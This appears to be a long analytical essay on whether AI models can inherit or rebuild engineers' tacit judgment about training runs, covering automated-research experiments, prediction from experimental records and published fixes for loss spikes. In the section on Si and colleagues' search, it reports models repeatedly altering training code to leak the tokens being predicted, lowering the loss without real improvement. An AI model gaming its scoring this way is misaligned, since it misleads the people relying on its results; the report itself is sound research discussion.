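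There is also some reason to doubt the scoring, because GPT-4o extracted the steps, wrote the replies in the first test and graded everything. Cho and colleagues got broadly similar results with other companies' models. Experienced tutors' ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a rank correlation of 0.71), but less well on usefulness (0.54). GPT-4o's replies also scored higher than those of the experts whose behaviour it was supposed to explain, so the scores may reflect politeness and consistency more than expertise.

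Still, the conversations helped, since replies based on steps that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations scored 0.28 points lower. Scores were low and unstable when it saw only one to three conversations, and became more stable when it saw more. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, got no benefit from the steps it extracted. So the method seems to need both a capable model and more than a few examples.

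The tutoring data is also unusually good for this purpose because it shows how a novice and an expert respond to the same mistake. The equivalent for model training would be a collection of loss spikes, each paired with what a new engineer and an experienced one decided to do about it. A developer could assemble this collection from its own history before its teams dispersed, and it would probably be more useful than another manual.

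### What written criteria miss

If experts' decisions reflect something that nobody has put into words, a model trained on those decisions should predict new ones better than any list of criteria does. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in 42 tasks across seven fields, including code, mathematics, law and fiction. They collected existing decisions, such as whether a maintainer merged a proposed change to a codebase, or which answer the asker accepted on a mathematics forum.

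They built three predictors for each task. The first used only checks a program can run, such as whether a code change makes a failing test pass. The second added written criteria that a language model scored, such as whether the message accompanying a change says what changed and why. For the third, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the texts, the decisions and the criteria scores.

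They measured each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. Guessing gives 0.5, so they counted only what lies above that:

share captured by criteria = (AUC of criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of trained model − 0.5)

For readers' votes on short stories, the criteria reached 0.665 and the trained model 0.792. The share is therefore 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%, which leaves a gap of 43%. The gaps ranged from 8% to 28% across code tasks and from 8% to 26% across mathematics tasks. Written criteria captured most of what the trained model could predict in code and mathematics, but they missed a good part of it, even though people tend to think that only correctness matters in these fields. Automated checks of correctness barely predicted which mathematical answer people accepted, with an AUC of at most 0.55.

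Spangher and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap, but none worked. They drew on more than 53,000 criteria that people had written, had language models propose others, and estimated how much they had missed from the rate at which new criteria kept appearing. They improved the wording, tried stronger models as judges, and tried to remove the influence of irrelevant clues such as the time of posting. They also couldn't reconstruct the trained model's rankings from its scores on the criteria, so the model wasn't just weighting the same criteria better.

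They don't, however, equate the gap with tacit knowledge, because they arrived at it by ruling out other explanations, and some remain. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, so an experienced maintainer might state something that the automatic search missed. A maintainer's decision to merge a change also reflects the project's priorities, which may have little to do with the quality of the code. The gap tends to be larger where more people take part in a judgment (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks), as Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge would suggest, but they didn't test that explanation directly.

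Predicting what people prefer is also different from being right. The trained model succeeds when it agrees with a maintainer or a crowd, but an engineer who rolls back too far has made a bad decision even if every colleague would have done the same. The study is therefore most relevant to decisions that depend partly on what a team finds acceptable, such as whether to keep a slightly damaged model, and much less relevant to predicting what a loss curve will do next.

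Thorough interviews with a team about to disband would mainly yield criteria in words. In this study, such criteria missed up to about a quarter of what a model could learn about code from the decisions themselves. Keeping the decisions, along with what the engineers were looking at when they made them, would guard against that loss.

Later researchers could train on these records with little compute, even during a pause. The merge-prediction task used about 45,000 proposed changes. If each were 2,000 tokens long, training an 8-billion-parameter model on them twice would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold.

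### A comparison from virology

In virology, good scores on practical questions have not guaranteed practical success. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory problems whose answers are hard to find in print. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on it, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. But in a randomized trial reported in 2026, only 5.2% of novices with access to mid-2025 language models completed the set of laboratory tasks that formed the primary endpoint, compared with 6.6% of novices who had only the internet.

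So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The models might have lacked the relevant knowledge, or the novices might have failed to ask for it or lacked the manual skill to apply it. Manual skill hardly matters in model training, where all the work is on a computer and a model can often do it directly, so the comparison is probably too pessimistic for engineering. It is still a good reason to infer little from a model's answers to questions about loss spikes, and to put more weight on tests in which models judge actual machine-learning experiments.

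### Where the traces run out

Secrecy supports the first view and also counts against this one, because a model can learn only from traces it has seen. Published traces can also mislead. A settings file shows the learning rate that a team ended up with but not the four that failed, and a model that sees only the settings that worked may learn a subtly wrong rule. Supporters of the second view have little reply on this point, except that public traces extend well beyond papers, to code repositories, bug reports and complete accounts of open runs like K2-Horizon. These sources cover the important decisions better for some parts of training than for others.

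Even complete records might contain too few cases. For the coin task, Treutlein and colleagues calculated that it takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. Similarly, if skipping a batch of data fixes either 70% or 80% of loss spikes, a person or a language model would need at least 122 independent cases to find out which, and more if the answer depended on the size of the model being trained. Forty restarts from one checkpoint don't count as forty cases, because they all concern the same spike. The public record may therefore not contain enough evidence about remedies at the largest scale for any reader to extract a reliable rule.

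This applies to human experts as well. An engineer who has seen five large runs has at most five runs' worth of evidence about that scale, plus whatever carries over from smaller runs. Some of what looks like good judgment may be luck, but if her judgment is good, it must rest partly on general knowledge of how training behaves, which a model could also have.

Another objection is that a model might learn a rule but be unable to state or use it. This happened in the mixture task, where the finetuned models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but did poorly when asked which two functions had produced them, even with the options listed. In the functions task, the models could often write down a formula but were only slightly better than the baseline at combining it with another. So a model that predicts training logs well could still give bad answers when a new engineer asks it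 for a rule.

Being unable to state a rule isn't a serious fault in itself, since Polanyi's cyclist can't state the rules he rides by either. Instead of asking the model for a policy on loss spikes, the engineer could use the form in which it learned, giving it her log up to the spike and having it predict what comes next. But the most likely continuation is what an average engineer would have done, mistakes included. To get better advice, she would need to steer the model towards decisions that worked out, which is possible only if the logs it learned from recorded outcomes.

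An engineer who asks a model how far to rewind a training run after a spike would also have trouble checking the answer. When a colleague recommends going back 3,500 steps, she can ask why and judge the reasons. A model might give a made-up reason for a good recommendation or a plausible reason for a bad one, so she would have little to go on except its record on similar spikes. If it has no record, she can restart the run from the step it suggests and see whether the spike comes back.

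## The view that models can rebuild judgment by running experiments

An engineer who restarts a run to see whether a spike comes back is doing an experiment. Engineers got much of their judgment this way, from runs that failed or did something unexpected. The third view is that a model able to run experiments and keep the results could learn the same lessons itself, so it wouldn't matter much whether it had inherited them.

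The K2 Team's engineers changed their learning-rate schedule mid-run in response to what they saw, and didn't need a more experienced colleague to tell them to. The first teams to train very large models had no such colleagues. So someone who holds this view can accept that engineers never wrote down much of their judgment, and that it would disappear if the teams broke up, while claiming only that models could rebuild it with a manageable amount of experimentation.

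A model can use experimental results in three ways, and each leaves something different behind:

- Search guided by results: the model proposes changes, a program runs them, and the model builds its next proposals on the ones that worked. This leaves an improved recipe and a log of the attempts.
- Records in context: the model reads experimental records, which are stored descriptions of past changes with their measured results. This leaves nothing behind except the file.
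- Training on outcomes: someone adjusts the model's weights so that it proposes more of what worked. The lesson then stays in the model even if the records disappear.

### Search guided by results

Karpathy released an early public example, autoresearch, in March 2026, five months after he had found coding agents unhelpful on nanochat. According to Fortune (2026), he had an agent spend two days working on the training of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training. The same changes made a larger but still fairly small model train 11% faster.

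That is one experiment every four minutes and one success in 35. An engineer with good research taste would probably have needed far fewer attempts, but when a run takes minutes, trying everything takes less time than developing taste. With runs as large as the K2 Team's, the same hit rate would cost far too much.

Yang (2026) makes the general case for search in a Stanford thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, arguing that AI can explore more ways of training a model than researchers could by hand. The thesis draws on experiments Yang ran with others. In Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, one language model proposed ideas in plain English, a model wrote the code, and a scheduler sent each experiment to available chips and returned the score.

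The system worked on two problems. In the post-training problem, it had to improve a standard reinforcement-learning recipe that teaches mathematics to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the pretraining problem, it had to bring a 124-million-parameter model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. The search ran for ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas. After the first round, some ideas were variants of earlier successes and the rest had to be new. The share of variants started at about half and then grew.

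| Problem | Starting recipe | Best recipe from search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training (accuracy, higher is better) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pretraining (time to target loss, lower is better) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human score of 68.8% was the best entry from students in a Stanford course, while the human time of 2.1 minutes was the record in a long-running public contest. The contest's code was public, so the models may have seen some of it in training, but their result was still more than nine times slower. Ten rounds of search were enough to match a good student but fell far short of what a community had built up over many attempts.

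The models learned from the results, at least within a search. GPT-5 found better pretraining recipes when it could see earlier scores than when it produced the same number of ideas without them. But GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet soon stopped improving, and only Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving over more rounds. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may well keep improving for longer. Si and colleagues didn't test whether the winning recipes would help larger models or work on other data.

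People also had to help judge which results to believe. During development, the models repeatedly changed the training code in ways that gave the network access to the tokens it was supposed to predict, which lowered the loss without improving the network. Si and colleagues rewrote the final evaluation so that this would no longer work. An experienced engineer is suspicious when the loss falls too far too fast, but a search guided only by the score will build on the change that caused it.

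### Past results as evidence

A search produces results about one problem, but a developer that has trained models for years has mostly unpublished results from many problems. A model might be able to learn from those results without running any experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* by asking models to predict the outcomes of experiments. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research taste, points out that a researcher who can predict a result doesn't have to run the experiment.

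They collected 2,653 experimental records from nine set-ups that covered pretraining, post-training and the running of finished models. The experiments took 171,862 GPU-hours on H100 chips, or about 65 each. Each record gives the starting recipe, the exact change and the measured result, and the collection includes harmful changes and failed runs. A language model, usually Claude Opus 5, then predicted the effect of changes whose results it hadn't seen, either with records in its context or without them.

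Wang and colleagues measured success mainly by rank correlation, which asks whether the predictor puts the changes in the right order. If d is the difference between a change's predicted rank and its actual rank, and n is the number of changes, then without ties

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

A perfect order gives 1, a reversed order gives −1, and guessing gives about 0. With four changes, a predictor that swaps the best two and ranks the others correctly has Σd² = 2, so it scores 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

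With records from the same set-up, the average rank correlation rose from 0.506 to 0.774 across five set-ups. Even the smallest collection, 34 records of reinforcement learning on code, raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62. A harder test used only records from other set-ups, as a team would have to when starting on an unfamiliar model. The average correlation over five pretraining set-ups then rose from 0.628 to 0.729. It rose in all five, but in two the gain was small enough that chance could explain it.

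These differences also led to better choices. When the predictor picked three experiments out of sixteen, records from the same set-up cut the average shortfall against the best available experiment by 58%, and records from other set-ups cut it by 52%. In a simulated research campaign that chose 24 experiments over eight rounds, the best change found was 15.8% better with records from the same set-up and 11.6% better with records from other set-ups. The simulation used outcomes that had already been measured and had only five repetitions, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

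Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models in one pretraining set-up. The models' rank correlations ranged from −0.362 to 0.621 without records, and from 0.638 to 0.896 with 320 records from that set-up. The weakest model with records did slightly better than the strongest model without them. Giving Claude Opus 5 more time to reason helped much less than giving it records. Its correlation rose from 0.609 at the lowest effort to 0.648 at the highest, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.892.

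### How accurate records can mislead

One change Wang and colleagues tested was a variant of the Muon optimizer, which they tried on a small nanochat-style model. They measured its effect in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so a lower number is better.

A simple statistical method estimated this change's effect by taking the median effect of the most similar changes in the records from the other four set-ups. Most of those changes had helped, so it predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. The variant made the model 0.036 bits per byte worse. Repeated runs of the unchanged recipe typically differ by only about 0.006, so the worse result was unlikely to be due to chance.

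This is because the nanochat recipe already used Muon. In the other set-ups, similar-looking changes had presumably replaced something worse with Muon, but here the change replaced a version of Muon that already worked. Claude Opus 5, without any records, predicted that the variant would make the model 0.035 worse, which is almost exactly right.

The statistical method went wrong even though all its records were accurate, because the effect of a change depends on the starting point. Polanyi made the same point about written instructions. Across all the nanochat tests, the method's rank correlation was −0.17, worse than guessing. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.57 without records and 0.71 with the same records.

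So a reader must already understand a good deal about training to use the records, and in these experiments the models got that understanding from text. This weakens the claim that inheritance doesn't matter. The experiments show models adding to inherited knowledge, and nobody has shown a model building judgment from experiments alone.

### Training on outcomes

Si and colleagues also tried this third route, using reinforcement learning. For the pretraining problem, they ran 128 ideas per round on eight chips each, using 1,024 chips at once. The average score improved, but the best score did not.

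The reason was that the model, Qwen3-30B, converged on two simple ideas. One replaced a standard component of the network with a similar one (LayerNorm with RMSNorm), and the other averaged the weights from successive checkpoints. In the first round, 51 of the 128 ideas were one of these two, and after 68 rounds, 119 were. An idea whose code failed to run scored zero, and more elaborate ideas failed more often. So the model mainly learned to propose ideas whose code would run. This helps the average score but does little for research, where one excellent idea is worth more than many safe ones.

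Running every idea is also very expensive. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, estimated the cost of training a model this way on realistic pretraining experiments. With 100 updates, 32 research situations per update and 8 proposals per situation, the model would make 25,600 proposals. Training a 486-million-parameter model on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip, so running every proposal would take 1,152,000 GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million. The 45-hour figure is on the high side, since the experiments they actually ran averaged about 14 hours, but even at that length the total would be around 350,000 GPU-hours.

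Their method, LM2LM, avoids most of these runs by using a second language model to predict the results:

1. The proposer, an open-weight model called Qwen3.8-27B, reads a description of a training set-up along with results from earlier experiments on it, and suggests changes.
2. The predictor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, estimates how much each change would help, using experimental records in its context. Training then adjusts the proposer's weights towards the changes with the highest predictions.
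3. Every so often, a third model writes the code for 30 to 40 of the changes that the predictor rates highest, and the system actually runs them.
4. The measured results go into the predictor's records, and training continues with the corrected predictor.

The predictor started with 100 records, and three rounds of correction brought the total to 200. Over the same period the proposer made about 24,600 suggestions, so the system tested roughly one in 250. The real runs and the predictions cost about $40,000, and training the proposer cost another $16,000.

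Lin and colleagues then tested the proposer on model sizes and training budgets that it hadn't trained on, by actually running its suggestions. For ordinary language models, which predict text from left to right, its suggestions improved the loss by an average of 0.0171 bits per byte. GPT-6 Sol's suggestions improved it by 0.0065 without records and 0.0062 with 300 records in its context. The proposer, a much smaller model, therefore did better on average than GPT-6 Sol, which had been predicting its results. It also did better on diffusion language models, which can fill in text in other orders.

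The average hides a lot of variation, though:

| Family of models to improve | Test situations | Qwen3.8-27B with 300 records | GPT-6 Sol with 300 records | Qwen3.8-27B after LM2LM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 29 | −3.6 | −1.2 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3 | 12 | 31.3 | 29.8 | 67.6 |
| NanoChat | 17 | −2.2 | 0.7 | −1.9 |
| Marin | 2 | 4.6 | 16.6 | 15.2 |

The numbers are average improvements in thousandths of a bit per byte, so a negative number means the suggestions made results worse on average. The 12 Qwen3 situations account for about four fifths of the trained model's total gain. The trained model beat GPT-6 Sol with records in only 52% of situations, and on NanoChat it lost to GPT-6 Sol in all 17. Lin and colleagues say there was little left to improve in the NanoChat recipe. A good engineer might have recognized this and suggested smaller changes. Across the four families, 39% of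 the trained model's suggestions made things worse.

The Qwen3 result doesn't seem to come from memorizing what works for Qwen3. In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues removed the Qwen3 family from both the training and the predictor's records, and the resulting proposer still averaged 53.7 on Qwen3, against 21.6 for GPT-6 Sol with records. This is probably the best evidence so far that a model can use experimental outcomes to learn something general about improving models.

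### What happens when nobody updates the records

Lin and colleagues also trained a proposer with a predictor that kept its original 100 records throughout. Early in training, this predictor picked the better of two suggestions from the proposer 72% of the time. After 128 steps it was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. A predictor that received regular corrections was still right 61% of the time.

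A predictor can become worse than chance without changing if the proposer changes, as it did here. Any predictor overrates some ideas, and training pushes the proposer towards whatever the predictor rates highly. Before long, many of the proposer's suggestions are ideas the predictor overrates.

A change to the number of tokens the NanoChat model processes before each update shows how this happens. The original records contained nothing about the change, and the predictor estimated that it would help when it actually did harm. At first, about 30% of the proposer's NanoChat suggestions included it, and without corrections this share grew to 79%. With corrections, the system tried the change seven times and got worse results in five. The predictor then rated the change lower, and its share of suggestions fell to 8%.

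The choice of experiments also mattered. When Lin and colleagues chose the test runs at random instead of taking the ones the predictor ranked highest, the average gain fell from 17.1 to 10.8 thousandths of a bit per byte. In one random batch, an unusual replacement for part of the attention mechanism happened to improve an OLMo-3 model. The predictor generalized from this one success, and the change eventually made up more than half of the proposer's suggestions for OLMo-3 test models, even though it made them worse on average.

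The uncorrected predictor resembles the weapons laboratories' programs during the test moratorium. The gap between its predictions and the measured results widened sharply as training went on, and nothing inside the loop revealed this. A model that spent a five-year pause refining its ideas against its own predictions could end up giving confident but bad advice. To avoid this, it would need to keep running experiments, even if only a few hundred small ones.

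### Whether notes amount to skill

Some people doubt that a model with a file of records has acquired any skill. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more optimistic. It argues that models are getting better at using written memories and long documents, and that this ordinary kind of continual learning should be "becoming quite useful over 2026 and 2027". The post also mentions that when models had a stored note about an apple, one ignored it and another always brought it up. Using a record well includes recognizing when not to use it, as the Muon example showed.

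A reader commenting on the newsletter Understanding AI argues the opposite, that some abilities come only from practice. The commenter says that a laboratory trying to repeat an experiment often has to fly in someone from the original team to show where they had to "kick the machine". The commenter traces this argument to Patel's remarks on continual learning and, before that, to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticized the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s. Similarly, a beginner at chess can look up any opening in a book, but strong players recognize good moves because they have played thousands of games.

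Lin and colleagues tested the same 27-billion-parameter model with notes and with practice, which allows a rough comparison of the two. Before training, and without notes, its suggestions made left-to-right language models worse by an average of 7.9 thousandths of a bit per byte. Its suggestions improved them by 4.0 when it had 300 records to read, and by 17.1 after it was trained on outcomes. Measured from the untrained baseline, reading the records produced about half the gain that training did. The objection looks partly right, because practice added a lot that notes did not, but the notes helped far more than a sceptic would expect.

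The comparison somewhat favors the trained model, which learned from the predictions of a stronger model, GPT-6 Sol, and probably absorbed some of what GPT-6 Sol knew as well as the lessons of the experiments. Notes also seem to help more with recognizing good ideas in someone else's list than with thinking of new ones. Records greatly improved Claude Opus 5's predictions in Wang and colleagues' tests. But when GPT-6 Sol had to come up with suggestions for left-to-right models, 300 records cut the share of harmful ones from 53% to 30% without raising the average gain, and with 100 or 200 records the average gain was lower than with none.

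Imitation worked worst of all. Fine-tuning the same model to reproduce the 300 recorded suggestions worsened its average result on left-to-right models, as did fine-tuning it on only the 114 that had succeeded. These results suggest that a few hundred examples of what to do help a model little without some account of how each one turned out. They aren't strong evidence against learning from experts' decisions, because the recorded suggestions were sampled from a library of possible changes rather than chosen by an experienced engineer.

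### What a pause would need to preserve or destroy

These experiments support two readings. Models may learn judgment and carry it in their weights, as the results on the unfamiliar Qwen3 family suggest. Or most of the value may be in the records, with a reasonably capable model able to supply the rest. The comparison of 13 models favours the second reading, and so does a check in which Lin and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol judge the same suggestions twice, changing only the records it was given. Near the end of training, its accuracy was 46% with the original records and 61% with the updated ones.

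The second reading seems closer to the truth for predicting results, but something useful for coming up with ideas does end up in the weights. The difference matters for a pause because governments and companies can keep or destroy records and weights separately.

Suppose a treaty requires developers to destroy their strongest models, to slow down anyone who might break it. If the developers keep their experimental archives, a weaker model could use them to recover much of the lost ability to choose experiments. The archives would also be hard to find because they are small. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, 536 records fitted into a context of a million tokens, which is around four megabytes of text. The weights of the largest K2 model take up about 750 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

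If the aim is instead to let a lawful programme restart safely in 2040, the archives are among the cheapest things to save. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping descriptions of each experiment's set-up, change and outcome, including experiments that brought no improvement, which public papers leave out. Large archives would also make the companies that hold them more powerful, a risk Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

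Experiments can also turn judgment into written rules. The library of changes that Lin and colleagues used contains 40 reviewed entries for left-to-right models. According to one entry, lowering the learning rate further at the end of training helps if the current recipe stops above zero, but may do harm if the recipe already goes to about zero. In earlier runs, this kind of change had improved results in all 15 tests on OLMo-3 and 3 of 4 on Qwen3, but only 1 of 8 on Marin, whose recipe already goes to zero. An engineer might once have called this a feel for schedules. But the K2 Team had trouble with very low learning rates in a far larger run, which is a reason to be careful about where such a rule applies.

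A pause like the one described earlier would still allow most of this work. By the draft treaty's figures for the H100, the average experiment in Wang and colleagues' collection used at most 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a fortieth of the monitoring threshold. Training on outcomes would also fall within the draft's limits. In LM2LM, updating the proposer's weights took 1,131 hours of B200 time, or just under 10²² FLOP at the chip's full rated speed. That is about a tenth of what the draft would allow for further training of a large existing model. Negotiators who wanted to stop models from rebuilding judgment this way would have to restrict the research itself or the total computing used for small runs.

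The experiments are still fairly narrow. In all of them, a model chose a change before the run started and received the final score afterwards. None involved a decision in the middle of a run, such as how far to roll back after a spike, and LM2LM kept the training data fixed, so the proposer learned nothing about data mixtures. People also chose the score used to measure success. The pretraining runs were tiny by frontier standards, and a pause would let people repeat only small runs. For large runs, people would have to rely on existing records until training resumed, with no new results to correct them.

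## Training instabilities: what is published and what is left to judgment

All three views depend on how much of engineers' judgment is unwritten. Training instabilities, in which the loss jumps or diverges instead of falling, are a good test case because they are expensive, so engineers think hard about them, and because developers have published a lot about them since 2022. For at least two causes, the published work is now detailed enough for an outsider to work through the arithmetic.

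### Attention scores that grow too large

Nearly all large language models use attention, a mechanism through which each token draws information from earlier ones. The model runs many copies of it in parallel, called heads. In each head, it computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for every token it can draw on. The score for a pair is

score = q · k / √d

where d is the number of entries in each vector. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.

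If three scores are 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. If training multiplies every score by ten, the weights become 99.995%, 0.005% and practically zero. Engineers call this saturation. The sensitivity of a weight p to its own score is p(1 − p). For the largest weight, this falls from 0.22 to 0.00005, which leaves almost no signal for correcting a mistake during training.

A saturated head can also change its output abruptly. If two tokens score 1,000 and 995, the first gets 99% of the weight. If the first score then drops by 1%, to 990, the second token gets 99%. A small parameter update can therefore completely change the head's output, which is one plausible cause of a jump in the loss.

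Scores can grow quickly because the model produces queries and keys with two separate sets of weights. If both sets double, the scores quadruple. The usual remedy is to normalize the vectors before comparing them:

q̂ = q / √(mean of the squared entries of q), and likewise for k

Each normalized query or key vector with d entries has length √d, so no attention score can exceed √d, which is about 11 when d is 128. Many models then multiply the normalized vectors by learned factors, which can loosen this limit. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes normalizing queries and keys this way in a model with about a trillion parameters.

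The developers of Kimi K2, another model of about that size (unrelated to the K2 Team's), could not use this remedy. Their attention design saves memory by never fully constructing the keys when the model is in use. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an alternative, QK-Clip, which acts on the weights instead. After each update, the training program looks up the largest score S in each head. If S is above a threshold τ, the program calculates

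γ = min(1, τ / S)

and, in the simplest case, multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √γ each. With a threshold of 100 and a largest score of 400, γ is 0.25, so both sets of weights halve and the largest score falls back to 100.

The Kimi K2 team saw the need to clip attention scores in a smaller model with 53 billion parameters, where the largest scores quickly passed 1,000. In the full run, 12.7% of attention heads triggered the clip at least once in the first 70,000 steps, and none did afterwards. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

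### Output logits that drift

A model's final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The average logit should therefore not matter, yet runs in which it drifts far from zero tend to fail. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, explain this in four steps:

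1. Each training example pushes the correct token's logit up by exactly as much as it pushes the others down, so the pushes add up to zero.
2. AdamW, the most common optimizer, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients usually are. (A gradient is the direction and size of the change that training calls for.) Common and rare tokens have gradients of different sizes, so after the division the pushes no longer cancel. The average logit moves a little at each step.
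3. Chips usually do this arithmetic in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only about eight binary digits of each number. The larger the logits, the coarser the rounding.
4. Rounding eventually blurs the differences between logits, which are all that matter for the prediction, and soon afterwards the loss diverges.

Two logits of 2.4 and 1.6 give probabilities of 69% and 31%. If both drift up by 300, they become 302.4 and 301.6. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, so both round to 302 and the probabilities become 50% each.

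The engineers who trained PaLM introduced the standard remedy, a penalty called z-loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ (log Z)², where Z is the sum of e^logit over the vocabulary

With the usual λ of 0.0001, the penalty in this example rises from 0.0008 before the drift to 9.2 after it, so pulling the logits back would lower the loss substantially.

Chen and colleagues studied small models at deliberately high learning rates. Two of their 404-million-parameter runs had almost the same loss for most of training, until the one with the higher learning rate got permanently worse. An engineer watching only the loss would have had no warning, but the size of the logits was growing faster and faster in the run that failed. The paper therefore provides a cause, a remedy, and a measurement that an inexperienced engineer might not have thought to make.

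### Learning rates and gradient clipping

High learning rates also cause spikes more directly. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares training to a ball in a valley. Near the valley floor, each step multiplies the ball's distance from the floor by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate and c is the curvature, or how steeply the walls bend upwards. If c is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.95, the limit is a curvature of 2.11. In the paper's example, the ball starts where the valley is too narrow, and the loss rises tenfold within two steps. But the bouncing carries the ball along the valley to a wider part, where the curvature is 2.01, and the spike ends on its own as the ball settles.

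Engineers also limit how far any single step can go, by clipping the gradient g:

g ← g × min(1, limit / length of g)

Gradient clipping with a limit of 1 shrinks a gradient of length 4 to a quarter of its size. *K2-Horizon* reports that this limit took effect on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase of the largest model's pretraining and 0.5% in the second. The loss still spiked many times, and the gradient's length gave little warning. Each standard deviation of increase in that length over the preceding ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike, but earlier changes did not help predict one.

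### How the early fixes became public

In 2022 Meta published a paper and a logbook about OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of all the development notes, which Meta AI later said it hoped would help newcomers to the field. Engineers who took turns on call wrote the 114-page logbook between November 2021 and January 2022. The run was making progress only 52% to 59% of the time, according to a calculation in *OPT-175B*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website.

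Much of the lost time came from hardware failures, which had nothing to do with judgment about the training loss. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) attribute at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones to these failures.

Zhang and colleagues wrote down how they chose a checkpoint to restart OPT from after the loss diverged, a choice the K2 Team leaves to an engineer. OPT used an older 16-bit format in which small gradients can round to zero. To prevent this, the software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor and lowered the factor whenever a number became too large for the format. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor tended to collapse and the final layer's activations (the numbers it outputs) tended to surge. So they restarted from points where the factor was still at least 1 and the activations then shrank.

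Half of this rule is now out of date. Runs in bfloat16, like the K2 Team's, generally don't need a scaling factor, because the format can represent a much wider range of numbers than float16. A model that learned the rule from the OPT paper would have to account for this when advising an engineer today. The advice about activations might still be useful.

The paper also reports fixes that failed or only partly worked. Switching to a simpler optimizer stopped progress, so the team switched back. Resetting the scaling factor fixed some divergences but not others. The paper explains less about the original settings. Its table lists a peak learning rate for the 175-billion-parameter model that is 50% higher than the 66-billion-parameter model's, although larger models usually get lower rates. The paper gives no reason for this, and lowering the rate turned out to help.

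According to *COPUS*, Google's engineers saw about 20 loss spikes while training PaLM. Besides rewinding and skipping data, they tested whether the data was to blame by training on the same batches from a different checkpoint. No spike appeared, so the spikes came from the combination of those batches and a particular model state, not from the batches alone.

Later work supports this. *Every FLOP Counts* attributes spikes to specific interactions between the data and the optimizer's state. In Chen and colleagues' small models, skipping the batches that set off a fast spike only postponed the next one. The K2 Team's trouble near step 199,555 looks similar, since rolling back further got the run past it.

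This makes it less clear why PaLM's remedy worked. Skipping the batches may have helped simply because any change would have slightly altered the course of training. So for years engineers could read how to handle a spike, but nobody could tell them why the method worked.

QK-Clip is a bigger advance than any of these rescues because it prevents one type of spike. An engineer who uses it may never need to know how to save a run from exploding attention scores. Advances like this make some judgment unnecessary, and losing that judgment during a pause would do no harm.

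### Adapting a published formula

Using QK-Clip on a different model takes some understanding of why it works. *Motif 3* (2026) describes applying it to a model in which several query heads share one set of key weights. The first rule the developers tried kept shrinking the shared weights toward zero, faster than training could restore them, presumably because several heads could each trigger a reduction in the same weights.

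*Kimi K2* contains a hint that might have prevented this problem. Its method leaves one shared part of the keys unchanged "to avoid effect across heads". An experienced engineer might have read that clause as a warning about sharing in general. The Motif developers found the problem in preliminary experiments, which they would have run even without the hint.

The threshold also takes some interpretation. *Kimi K2* uses a value of 100 and reports that a stricter threshold of 30 did no harm in a small model, but it doesn't explain how either number was chosen. It says that scores around 1,000 usually lead to instability. Yet *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) found scores of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model that works well. More than two dozen of its heads exceeded 100. When the researchers trained the model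 further, the largest score stayed within 1% of its starting value, and they concluded that the model needed no clipping.

These findings are compatible if the danger is growth in scores during pretraining rather than high scores alone. Someone who had memorized "above 100 is dangerous" would have intervened in Qwen unnecessarily.

### Telling one cause from another

The remedies help only an engineer who has worked out which problem she has, and different problems can produce very similar loss curves. The team behind a chemistry model, in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), listed the possible causes of its irreversible spikes and tested them:

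- Lowering the learning rate a lot prevented the spikes but left the model with a higher final loss.
- Raising the weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters, delayed them.
- Smaller batches brought them on sooner.
- Changing the order of the data didn't get rid of them, and the team couldn't trace them to any particular data.
- Numerical precision had no effect.

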